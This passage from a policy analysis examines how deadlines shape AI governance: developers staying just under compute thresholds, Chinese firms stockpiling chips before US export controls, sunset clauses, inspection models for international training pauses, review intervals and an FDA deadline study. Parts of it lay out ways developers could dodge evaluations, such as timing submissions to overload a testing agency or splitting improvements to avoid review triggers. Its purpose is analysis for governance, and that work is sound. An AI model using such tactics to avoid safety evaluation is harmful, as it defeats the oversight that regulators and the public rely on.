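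The same forecast roughly indicates how many developers might be tempted. It projects about 15 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. It also assumes that total compute rises about tenfold with each tenfold increase in model size, which implies a similar number of models in each tenfold range. If those models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only two or three a year would have a best size between 1 and 1.49 times any given threshold. The true number near 10^25 is probably higher, because the underlying data leave out many smaller models. Even so, it could take years to collect enough cases for a convincing test.

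### What training compute leaves out

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It chose the measure because a single number reflects both model size and the amount of training data, and because developers can estimate it fairly easily. They can make that estimate before training begins, which helps with a rule that applies early.

Better algorithms let developers get the same performance with less compute, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes as the most widely discussed threat to compute-based rules. If the compute needed for a given result halves every year, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2029 would match one trained with 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its developer could reach that performance without ever crossing the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The researcher Sara Hooker, whom the paper quotes, concludes that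 fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Developers also improve models after the main training run, for example by rewarding them for correct answers. These methods can add a lot of capability with relatively little compute. The laws partly account for this. California counts the compute used for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a model whose main run ends at 9 × 10^25 operations could cross the threshold through later training. But a small amount of later training may make a model much more capable while barely changing the total.

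None of the thresholds counts the compute a model uses to answer questions. A model can do better without further training by working longer on each problem, or by trying many solutions and keeping the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests as an illustration, without measurements, that such a design might match a conventional model trained with a hundred times as much compute. Epoch's experience is consistent with this. It could not infer the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores, because those models use so much extra compute to answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends that any measure of performance include both training compute and the compute used to answer.

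Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that if capability came increasingly from such methods, more companies could build dangerous models and regulators could no longer rely on watching a few very large runs. At the time, several developers were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs. They also had commercial reasons to adopt these methods, including a limited supply of training data, so a shift towards them is not evidence that developers were avoiding the law.

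The methods reduce what a developer loses by staying under a threshold, if it has a reason to do so. If extra compute when the model is used recovered half of what the developer in the example loses by shrinking its run, the developer would shrink runs planned at up to 1.76 times the threshold to the threshold itself, and the delay would grow from 3.5 months to almost five.

Ansari still considers training thresholds useful as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely. The filter works best if developers just below the threshold can't be sure of escaping attention. The Commission can designate smaller models, but developers will take that risk seriously only if they expect it to use this power.

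## Buying AI chips before export controls

The United States has tightened its controls on AI chips for China several times since October 2022, and Chinese companies have repeatedly tried to buy chips before the next restriction. This is the best-documented front-loading in the AI industry, although the companies were hurrying purchases rather than training runs or releases. Chip purchases appear in order books, customs records and suppliers' accounts, while a developer that trims a training run to stay under a threshold leaves little public trace.

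### Why chips are easy to buy early

Chips store well and work for several years. Export rules normally cover only future shipments, as Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* explains, so a buyer can usually keep chips delivered even a day before a ban, much like trucks bought before a new engine standard.

A company may stockpile chips against an export ban that nobody has announced, much as American importers stockpiled Chinese goods when there was a small chance that tariffs on them would rise. Suppose the company needs a $12,000 chip in July and buys it in April. Three months' interest at 6 per cent a year costs $180. If a dollar buys 50 per cent more computing each year, the same computing power would also be about $1,160 cheaper in July, so buying early costs about $1,340 in total. If going without the chip would cost the company $10,000 in lost business,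 buying early is worthwhile once the chance of a ban before July exceeds about 13 per cent.

### Two rounds of controls

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) released its first broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with the H800, a weaker version of its H100 that it could still sell in China. Chinese companies could keep buying chips, so they had less reason to stockpile them.

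A year later the Bureau restricted the H800 too. It announced the new rule on 17 October 2023, and the rule was generally due to apply from 17 November. But on 23 October the US government told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied immediately to its data-centre chips, including the H800, according to Nvidia's filing of 24 October. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted press reports that further updates would come at least annually. From then on, Chinese buyers could expect another rule but didn't know when it would come. The amount of notice buyers got varied widely.

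| Restriction | Made known | Applied | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's H800 and similar chips | 17 October 2023 | 23 October 2023 | Six days |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2 December 2024 | About a month later | About a month |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Mostly due 15 May 2025, but never enforced | Four months |
| H20 chips | 9 April 2025 | Same day | None |
| Renting out chips abroad | 16 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | Three days |

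Chips from the early rounds stayed useful. In 2025, Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, said many large models still relied on previously bought H100s and H800s for training, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. By then, any H800 that Nvidia had lawfully sold in China was at least a year old.

### A month to buy memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies data to the processor in an AI chip. Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies began buying more of it from Samsung in early 2024 because they expected American export curbs, according to unnamed sources cited in The Jakarta Post (2024). China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year.

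The United States announced the memory restrictions on 2 December, along with new limits on chipmaking equipment, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. The Decoder, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month before the restrictions began. SemiAnalysis put China's total stockpile at 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. Epoch AI also estimates December's shipments at 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, and says the controls then effectively closed the Chinese market.

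Samsung shipped its other 4.4 million stacks over the previous eleven months, an average of 400,000 a month, so December's figure was more than 17 times the earlier average. These are outside estimates rather than Samsung's own accounts, but ordinary growth in demand could hardly explain such a jump followed by a near-total stop. This is probably the clearest case of front-loading in AI.

The 13 million memory stacks were enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascend chips of all kinds in 2025, so the memory would have lasted about two years if each chip needed as much as a 910C. But SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, perhaps because Huawei was not the only user or because some of the memory had already gone into chips. Huawei estimated that its own stockpile would cover a year's production,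 according to a CSIS report cited by TrendForce.

Memory is useful only when attached to processors. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside chips, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of export controls. Huawei therefore built its stockpile both by buying before the controls applied and by evading them.

Chinese companies also stocked up on chipmaking equipment. The Decoder attributes this partly to Japan and the Netherlands, which were slow to adopt the American controls, giving buyers more time. The equipment could matter for longer than stockpiled chips, since it can keep making new chips after the old ones are obsolete. For a similar reason, a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) restricts equipment sales more tightly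 than sales of chips, which typically last only a few years.

### The rush for the H20

After export controls stopped Nvidia from selling the H800 in China, it made an even weaker chip for that market, the H20, and launched it in the first half of 2024. That year, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing for a ban on the H20. KrASIA's sources say the three companies asked Nvidia to deliver about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025, according to The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips*.

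Those orders had quadrupled, but Nvidia's sales had not grown as much. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* concludes that purchases had quadrupled by comparing the orders with Nvidia's average Chinese revenue of about $4.27 billion a quarter in the previous year. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20, with no grace period. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s since its quarter began on 27 January, according to Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). It could not ship another $2.5 billion that quarter, and it expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next.

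The three sums add up to $15.1 billion, which makes the reported $16 billion in orders believable. Chips worth less than a third of the $15.1 billion reached customers before the restriction. In the following quarter, Nvidia shipped no H20s to China, and its sales to customers billed there fell to $2.8 billion from $3.7 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune (2025).

This case has direct evidence of motive, unlike the model releases around the EU's dates. An unnamed executive at a large Chinese technology company told KrASIA that the industry had widely expected the curb and that every major company had stockpiled H20s. But companies also had other reasons to buy. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had released popular low-cost models, and Tencent began adding them to its app WeChat in February, which greatly increased Tencent's need for computing power. The server maker H3C also warned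 of a shortage, which would lead customers to order early even if they didn't expect a curb.

### How many months the H20s covered

SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would sell just over a million H20s in 2024 for $12 billion, or roughly $12,000 a chip and $1 billion a month (TechNode, 2024). SemiAnalysis later put actual sales at about a million, according to Business Day's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production* (2025).

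At that price, $4.6 billion buys about 383,000 chips, or 4.6 months of demand at the 2024 rate. But customers needed chips during the 2.4 months from 27 January to 9 April. Subtracting those leaves a stockpile of about 183,000 chips, or 2.2 months of demand.

| Monthly need, compared with 2024 | Stockpile from the $4.6 billion delivered | Months covered by a million chips, had they all arrived |
|---|---|---|
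| Unchanged | 2.2 months | 12 |
| Half as high again | 0.7 months | 8 |
| Doubled | None | 6 |

Any H20s that companies had saved from 2024 would add to the stockpile. But if DeepSeek's success had doubled the need for chips, companies would have needed all the chips delivered in early 2025, leaving none of those to store. The companies clearly tried to build a large reserve, but whether they succeeded is much less certain.

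### How a stored chip loses value

The ban lasted about three months. The US government reversed it in July 2025, according to Quartz's *China is banning its tech firms from buying Nvidia's chips*. In December President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put a new licensing policy into effect in January. According to *Nvidia Approaches TSMC re China Demand for H200 AI Chips*, Chinese internet companies regarded the H200 as a significant upgrade and soon accounted for most of the more than 2 million on order for 2026.

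KrASIA puts the H20 at about a tenth of the H100's power for training and a fifth for *inference* (running a finished model). Suppose an H200 performs no better than an H100 and costs $30,000, an illustrative price. A company could then buy the equivalent of an H20's inference capacity for $6,000, or of its training capacity for $3,000. An H20 bought for $12,000 and stored since April 2025 would have lost half its value for inference and three quarters for training in less than a year.

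That loss would come mainly from the change in the law, since the H100 was already on sale in 2022. It would also affect only companies that could get H200s, and Beijing restricted imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia stopped all shipments of this generation of chips to China in November 2026, which made stored H20s worth more to their owners than the comparison suggests.

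Where companies can buy freely, stored chips lose value as better ones come out. Nvidia releases new chips every year and said in 2025 that its B300 would be 50 per cent faster than the B200 at one type of inference. If each year's new chip offered 50 per cent more computing for the same money, a stored chip would lose a third of its value in one year and 56 per cent in two. Software can also make older chips faster. Nvidia says its updates quadrupled the inference performance of the H100's generation over two years.

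High-bandwidth memory (HBM) seems to have held its value better. Epoch AI says HBM became the main limit on AI chip production in 2025, so a stack bought for about $200 in December 2024 probably became harder to replace.

### Shipments to Malaysia

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That gave companies in countries such as Malaysia four months to buy under the old terms.

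Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI, from January to April 2025, more than the $4.88 billion it imported in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The monthly average rose from about $0.4 billion to $1.6 billion. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* reports that imports grew from $1.12 billion in January to $2.74 billion in April, the last full month before the export-control deadline.

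This looks like a rush, but Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* gives other possible explanations. Companies may have been avoiding expected tariffs, smuggling chips into China, or processing equipment in Malaysia before sending it elsewhere. The customs data are also rough, because the category for computer systems covers cheap laptops as well as AI servers, and reports of Taiwan's March exports to Malaysia in that category range from $1.87 billion to $2.40 billion.

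In May the US government announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chinese companies kept renting computing power from data centres in the region, and by October 2026 remote access supplied an estimated 24 per cent of China's AI computing power, according to a think-tank report that Mint cites. Demand should have dropped after the announcement if the deadline had been the main reason for the purchases. Much of the increase in early 2025 therefore probably reflected lasting demand, with some purchases brought forward to beat the deadline.

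### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Companies can reserve rented computing power in advance, although they can't store it. In early November 2026, a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive led Chinese companies to fear new limits on renting chips abroad. Some contacted data centres about reserving capacity, and traders began stockpiling smuggled chips, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The report, published on 12 November, gives no quantities, and it mostly describes discussions, not signed contracts.

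The companies were worried about a bill awaiting action in the Senate, but the Bureau released its own rule first, on 16 November. The rule took effect three days later and requires suppliers to get a licence before sending chips to a data centre that rents out more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit equals roughly 750 H100s, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). Nvidia then paused orders from data centre operators in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

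A reservation made in early November may be of little use, because data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have only 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buying the chips outright also carries some risk. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that a data centre needs a new authorisation if it starts renting installed chips to Chinese companies above the limit. The Bureau even maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, though The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is openly sceptical of that position.

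The 90 days could also prompt another rush. Mint warns that the crackdown might lead smugglers to hurry chips from Malaysia into China, though no one has observed this.

### From stored chips to training runs

If an H20 trains models a tenth as fast as an H100, the estimated stockpile of 183,000 H20s could train models about as fast as 18,300 H100s. Assuming an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the stockpile could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 16 days. But several companies shared those chips, and the H20 is better suited to running models than to training them. Many of the chips were probably used to answer questions from WeChat users and never to train a large model.

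The chip purchases are also poor evidence of how developers would respond to a safety test. Chinese companies bought early because they feared losing their supply. Developers could still buy chips after a testing rule took effect, so stockpiling wouldn't help them avoid the tests. The purchases are more relevant to rules that limit computing power itself, including a temporary halt on large training runs, during which developers could keep accumulating chips.

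Buying a chip three months early costs interest and some resale value but doesn't make any model less safe, whereas launching a model three months early may mean skipping tests. A stockpile can still make a later rush more dangerous, because a shortage of idle chips normally limits how much extra research a developer can do before a deadline. A developer with enough spare chips could start a large training run at short notice without taking chips away from its customers or safety researchers.

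## Temporary rules, pauses and scheduled reviews

Chinese companies hurried to buy chips because a restriction was about to begin. When a restriction is about to end, a developer may do better to wait, preparing while it lasts and acting the day after it ends. Scheduled reviews offer a milder version of the same choice, because a developer knows how long it has until the next check.

### When waiting pays

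In the imagined country, the testing rule ends on 1 January 2037 unless parliament renews it. A developer finishes a model m months before that date. It can release the model at once and pay the compliance cost K, or hold it back until the rule lapses and pay nothing. A finished model earns no money while it waits, so each month of delay costs about the same amount, d. Waiting pays if

m × d < K

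If K is $20 million and d is $2 million, waiting is worthwhile for at most ten months. The developer would hold back a model finished in April 2036 but test and release one finished in January 2036.

If parliament might renew the rule, waiting pays only if m × d is less than q × K, where q is the chance that the rule lapses on time. With an even chance, the longest wait that pays falls from ten months to five. If parliament does renew the rule, the developer has lost those months of sales and must still pay for the tests.

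The condition applies to costs that fall before release, such as outside testing. For running costs, such as regular audits, a developer that releases six months before the rule lapses pays for only those six months, so it would wait only if complying cost more each month than the model earned. A sunset clause is therefore most likely to delay releases when the rule requires something expensive before launch.

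Competition shortens the time a developer can wait before waiting stops being worthwhile. Suppose three developers have finished models and compete under the $200 million prize and contest formula from the earlier example. A developer that waits while both rivals release loses about $3.3 million in expected winnings in the first month, on top of the $2 million in lost sales. The longest wait that is still worthwhile falls from ten months to just under four.

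With six months to go, waiting would cost each of the three developers $12 million instead of $20 million, and if they all waited, each would keep its one-in-three chance of the prize. But a developer that released while the others waited would spend $8 million more and raise its expected winnings by about $21 million. All three therefore release and pay for the tests. Rivalry gives developers a reason to take the tests here, whereas before a new rule it gave them more reason to hurry to avoid them.

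If the law bans training runs above a certain size until January 2037, no developer can pay to go ahead sooner, so they compete to be best prepared when the ban ends, for example by testing their training code on smaller runs. Nobody appears to have documented an AI developer holding back a model until a rule expired, but few AI rules have expired so far.

### A freedom that will end

Governments can also free developers from rules for a limited time. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. If the provision had become law, developers would have known that state rules could return in 2035, and would have had reason to launch systems before then if those rules exempted existing ones.

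Ten years' notice would probably not have caused a ten-year rush, since the rush to buy trucks before the 2007 standard lasted only seven months despite years of notice. The longer-lasting effect might have been on the rules. By 2035 companies and public agencies would have depended on ten years' worth of unregulated systems, which would have strengthened the case for exempting those systems.

A permissive period can also arise by accident. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a national framework that would build on state laws such as California's and then override state rules on the same risks. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that Congress could override the state laws quickly, but the federal evaluation methods and trained assessors that the framework relies on would take years to develop. If Congress overrode the state laws before these were ready, developers would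 be under neither system in the meantime.

Developers would know that stricter rules were coming but not when, so they would find it hard to schedule a launch for the last week before the rules began. They would still have some reason to release each model as soon as they could, since any month might be the last without federal tests.

### Rushes before a tax credit expired

Data from the US wind industry show what happens when a favourable period keeps ending. The federal production tax credit pays the owner of a qualifying wind farm for each unit of electricity the farm produces in its first ten years. Congress usually renewed the credit for only a year or two at a time, but a farm that met the deadline kept the benefit for its full ten years.

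Congress let the federal tax credit for wind power expire three times between 1999 and 2004 and restored it retroactively each time, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. Installations were high in the twelve months before each expiry, as developers hurried to meet the deadline, and fell sharply the following year. Other policies also affected the totals, including a renewable energy requirement in Texas that helped make 2001 a record year. But the same rise and fall around three expiry dates is much better evidence that developers responded to the deadlines than a rise before just one would be.

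The developers hurried again even after Congress had restored the credit retroactively. They could see that a late project might still qualify, but apparently did not want to depend on that. AI developers may similarly hurry to meet a date that legislators have postponed before.

The largest swing came later, when the credit was due to expire at the end of 2012. Congress renewed it on 2 January 2013. Developers installed a record 13,131 megawatts in 2012 but only 1,087 in 2013, according to the industry association's figures in TriplePundit's *U.S. Wind Energy Could Double, But It’s Deja-vu All Over Again* (2014). IEEE Spectrum's *US Wind Power Growth Stalled in 2013* gives the same 2013 total, about as much as developers installed in an average month of 2012.

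The renewal came only a day or two late, but it did not prevent the slump. The association explained that suppliers had slowed in the months before the expected expiry and needed time to recover. Legislators who renew a rule at the last moment may therefore cause much of the disruption that earlier renewal could have avoided.

Wind farms previously had to be running by the deadline to qualify, but under the 2013 renewal they only had to have begun construction by the end of that year, as PES's *U.S. wind* explains. At the end of 2013 developers had a record 12,000 megawatts under construction, although they had finished very little that year. This fits the idea that developers rush whichever step the law requires by the deadline, though some of those projects would have started in 2013 anyway.

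The credit made up a large part of a wind project's earnings, so the wind figures are a poor guide to how much developers would rush to avoid a cheap safety report. They are more relevant to a deadline that determines whether a project is worthwhile, such as the start or end of a ban.

### An international limit with an end date

Treaties can create the same incentives for whole countries. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how an agreement to cap the computing power used for training should end. In the paper's scenario, the NATO countries and China sign, a few countries with weaker AI industries may stay out, and no signatory can physically switch off another's chips.

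A fixed time limit is easy to verify because it depends only on the date, so the signatories need not agree on whether AI has become safe. Several arms treaties provide a precedent. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, for example, was to last 15 years, with a possible five-year extension.

The weakness of a fixed limit is that its end date doesn't depend on the danger. A cap might end after five years with the main safety problems unsolved, or stay in force after researchers have solved them. Finke rates a fixed limit high for verifiability and precedent but low for accuracy, which matters most in the paper's ranking.

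An end date also helps developers prepare for much larger training runs, which they can do in the agreement's last years if they are confident that the signatories will not renew it. Signatories might then have to restrict these preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. The date would also give companies and other interested groups an obvious time to lobby governments over renewal.

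A safety condition for ending the cap could be more accurate, for example a council of experts agreeing that methods for controlling AI work. But companies that wanted the cap to end would try to satisfy its wording whether or not AI had become safer. Someone who wanted to keep the cap might also deliberately cause a serious AI incident if the agreement could end only after a period without one.

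Finke therefore recommends two stages. The agreement first runs for five years, during which the signatories set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the signatories accept the conditions, the cap stays until they are met. If the signatories cannot agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

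This weakens but does not remove the incentive to prepare for a known date. Unrestricted training might not follow the five years, but a government that wanted to end the cap could reject every set of conditions and then refuse the extension. Developers who expected their government to do so would have good reason to prepare for year five.

A signatory could also leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such data centre so far took about four months to build, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began could resume larger runs by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, since only about 28 per cent of 86 international agreements in an earlier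 study had notice periods that short or shorter. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships after the First World War, required two years.

The four months depend on noticing the construction early and on building times staying the same. If builders learned to finish in two months, the outsider could start training while the signatory was still bound by the cap.

### Catching up during a pause

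During a pause in AI development, a country can become better able to break the agreement even if its models don't improve. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers a leading country and a follower six months behind that both stop capability research but continue safety research. Their compute keeps growing, while the visible gap between their models stays the same. If the follower secretly resumes capability research at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it resumes after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7.

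The leader has to discover the secret programme and respond before the follower catches up. Gan combines this shrinking period with a game in which each country chooses whether to keep the agreement. The four possible outcomes have invented values:

- 3.2 for a country that breaks the agreement without a response
- 2.5 for each country if both keep it
- 1.0 for each if both race
- 0.6 for a country that keeps waiting while its rival advances

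A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time, and 1.0 if its rival does and resumes research too. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5. Cheating therefore stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 per cent. If inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of f times a month, and the other country has w months in which to respond, the required rate is

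f ≥ 0.383 / w

As w gets shorter, the inspections have to become more intensive. But they reduce each country's payoff by 27 × f, and each gains only 1.5 from the agreement compared with racing, so neither will accept a rate above about 0.056 a month. Inspections can be intensive enough and still acceptable to both countries only if w is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length after 18.9 months.

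| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Discovery rate needed, per month | Value of the agreement after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but they would cost so much that both countries would prefer a race, which is worth 1.0. In this example, the five-year pause by the United States and China in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (2035 to 2040) would last only with cheaper inspections or larger gains from cooperation.

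The 18.9-month figure depends heavily on the inputs and is not a forecast. Halving the cost of inspections lets the agreement hold until month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart its research, the limit falls to 10.9 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the first day, which is too quick for the agreement to begin at the original inspection cost.

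The game also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use even a temporary lead. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after it restarts. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating and the time limit would matter much less.

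Gan's figures also suggest that Finke's notice period may be too short for a long agreement. By Gan's equations, the follower's catch-up time falls below four months at about month 33. After that, a country that secretly resumed research on the day it gave notice could reach the frozen frontier before the notice ran out. The comparison is rough, because Finke proposes a cap on training runs and Gan models a halt to capability research.

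### What happens when the pause ends

The AI Futures Project describes compute left unused for capability research during an agreement as "dry tinder". Once the agreement ends, developers could use all of it for that research and advance very quickly. People would also have had less experience with the weaker systems that would otherwise have come first.

Companies can build up more than chips while a temporary rule is in force. The group notes that under a rule requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers, engineers could still find ways to run models more cheaply. Companies might also generate training data early and store it. A developer that had done both could begin a large training run soon after the rule lapsed.

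A pause can reduce the total danger even if progress is faster afterwards. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, assuming nobody learns anything about safety during it. The lab spends an extra year with a fairly safe model, but more compute then lets it pass through the more dangerous levels faster. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points from 75 per cent. A pause that starts after about month 12.8 raises the probability, because by then the current model is too dangerous to keep for an extra year.

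This depends on step hazard per month rising only in proportion to speed. After a year's pause, the lab at first advances twice as fast as it would have at the same capability level without the pause. If step hazard per month grows with the square of speed, the first steps after the pause are each twice as dangerous, which could turn the benefit of a pause without safety research into a loss.

The main reply is that safety research can continue during the pause. At Gan's assumed rate of learning, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the hazard of the next step to 36 per cent of what it would have been. Even if the faster pace doubles that hazard, it is still 71 per cent of the original. The lab's extra speed and extra safety knowledge both shrink at later levels, and by the model's formulas each step stays safer than it would have been without the pause unless the exponent is above about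 2.5. If safety research is half as productive, that threshold falls to about 1.75.

The reply is weaker if the pause also restricts safety research. The simplest pause that the AI Futures Project describes would reserve all compute for customers, partly because auditors may find it hard to tell safety research from capability research. In Gan's model, learning would then continue at half the usual rate. In reality it might slow more, since researchers need chips to run experiments on large models.

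Safety research can also make an agreement last longer. If both countries commit to equal safety research and inspectors can verify it, the safer outcome makes the agreement more valuable. In Gan's example, this moves the limit from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

The benefit of a pause for the world depends heavily on whether the first country to finish the takeoff period also ends the danger from the other. If it does, Gan's simulation puts the probability of catastrophe at 80 per cent when both countries race and 7 per cent when both pause for 24 months. If the follower's less safe programme instead runs to completion, the probability with a 24-month pause is 79 per cent, and the two years of research would have protected mainly the leader's own models.

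### What happens between reviews

Scheduled reviews give developers much less reason to wait, because a review may lead to no new requirement. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. A developer that expects an evaluation to lead to looser rules has some reason to wait for it, but legislators might then take years to make the change.

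Reviews of individual companies and models come more often. Besides reviewing their frameworks yearly, California's large developers normally send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months. Some companies have tied evaluations to progress as well as time. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic was to do a full assessment after a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, or after six months' worth of later improvements. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of such improvements. Both companies have since revised their policies.

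A five-month experiment fits easily between annual reviews. If a developer chose the start date at random, the experiment would overlap a review 42 per cent of the time. If reviews came every three months, it would always overlap at least one. Short intervals between reviews therefore prevent developers from scheduling such an experiment to avoid them, as long as the reviews cover experiments in progress and not only finished models.

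Fixed review intervals work less well when progress speeds up. In Gan's scenario, a lab that takes 18 months to complete the takeoff period has made only about 29 per cent of the progress by month 12. An annual review would examine the lab then and again at month 24, six months after it had finished. Even quarterly reviews would miss a lot, because half the capability gain and three quarters of the danger fall in the last three months.

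A trigger based on capability or effective compute adjusts to the pace of progress, but the developer usually does the measuring. The developer might delay a formal measurement until after an experiment, or divide an improvement into small changes that each seem too minor to count. There is no public evidence that a developer has done either to avoid an evaluation.

The AI Futures Project suggests that outside assessors should estimate the risk of a company's operations over a coming period, because a review after an irreversible catastrophe would come too late. A developer would then have to disclose planned experiments before starting them. The accuracy of the estimate would still depend on the accuracy of those plans.

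### When the government misses its deadline

Reviewers can face deadlines too. In OpenAI's proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend changes but could not block a launch. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or other capacity, the developer could release the model without penalty.

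Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. For example, if CAISI can evaluate two models a month and has two months from submission to finish each one, it can keep up with two submissions a month. But if developers submit eight models in the same week, it will finish only four by the deadline, and developers can then release the other four unevaluated.

Submissions could pile up without any developer planning it, since rivals often launch within weeks of each other and a coming rule could crowd their submissions together even more. But a developer that wanted to avoid an evaluation would have a reason to submit its model when the queue was already long. With only about five leading developers in the United States, a few unexpected releases could also overload CAISI.

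A reasonable argument for the proposal is that, without a deadline, an underfunded agency could hold up a safe model indefinitely, and a government could use delay to punish a company it disliked. Khan accepts that avoiding a single government gatekeeper has value, but thinks the design gives up the system's only firm means of stopping a release. Anthropic's competing proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

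Developers would also have to publish CAISI's findings and could face liability for severe harm. These provisions give a developer some reason to cooperate even when it could legally go ahead. But liability for a catastrophe comes only after the harm is done, and an unfinished evaluation may leave no findings to publish.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A reviewer may also meet its deadline by working less carefully. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced this pressure since 1992, when drug companies agreed to pay substantial fees in return for faster decisions. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90 per cent of new drug applications within ten months.

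In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved shortly before these deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later, meaning that the FDA withdrew them or added a *black box* warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. The original figures were 14 per cent for these drugs and 3 per cent for the rest.

The FDA pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter admitted that the researchers had missed four or five black box warnings, but said that many were also missing from the agency's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the revised figures for approvals between 1993 and 2005.

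| | Drugs | Original share with serious problems | Revised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved close to the deadline | 88 | 14% | 15% |
| Other approvals | 226 | 3% | 5% |

The correction reduced the difference from nearly fivefold to threefold. The revised percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so misclassifying a few drugs could noticeably change the result.

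The figures don't prove that hurried reviews caused the problems. A complicated drug may take longer to review, which pushes the decision towards the deadline, and may also be more likely to cause problems later. In that case, another month of review might not have prevented the harm.

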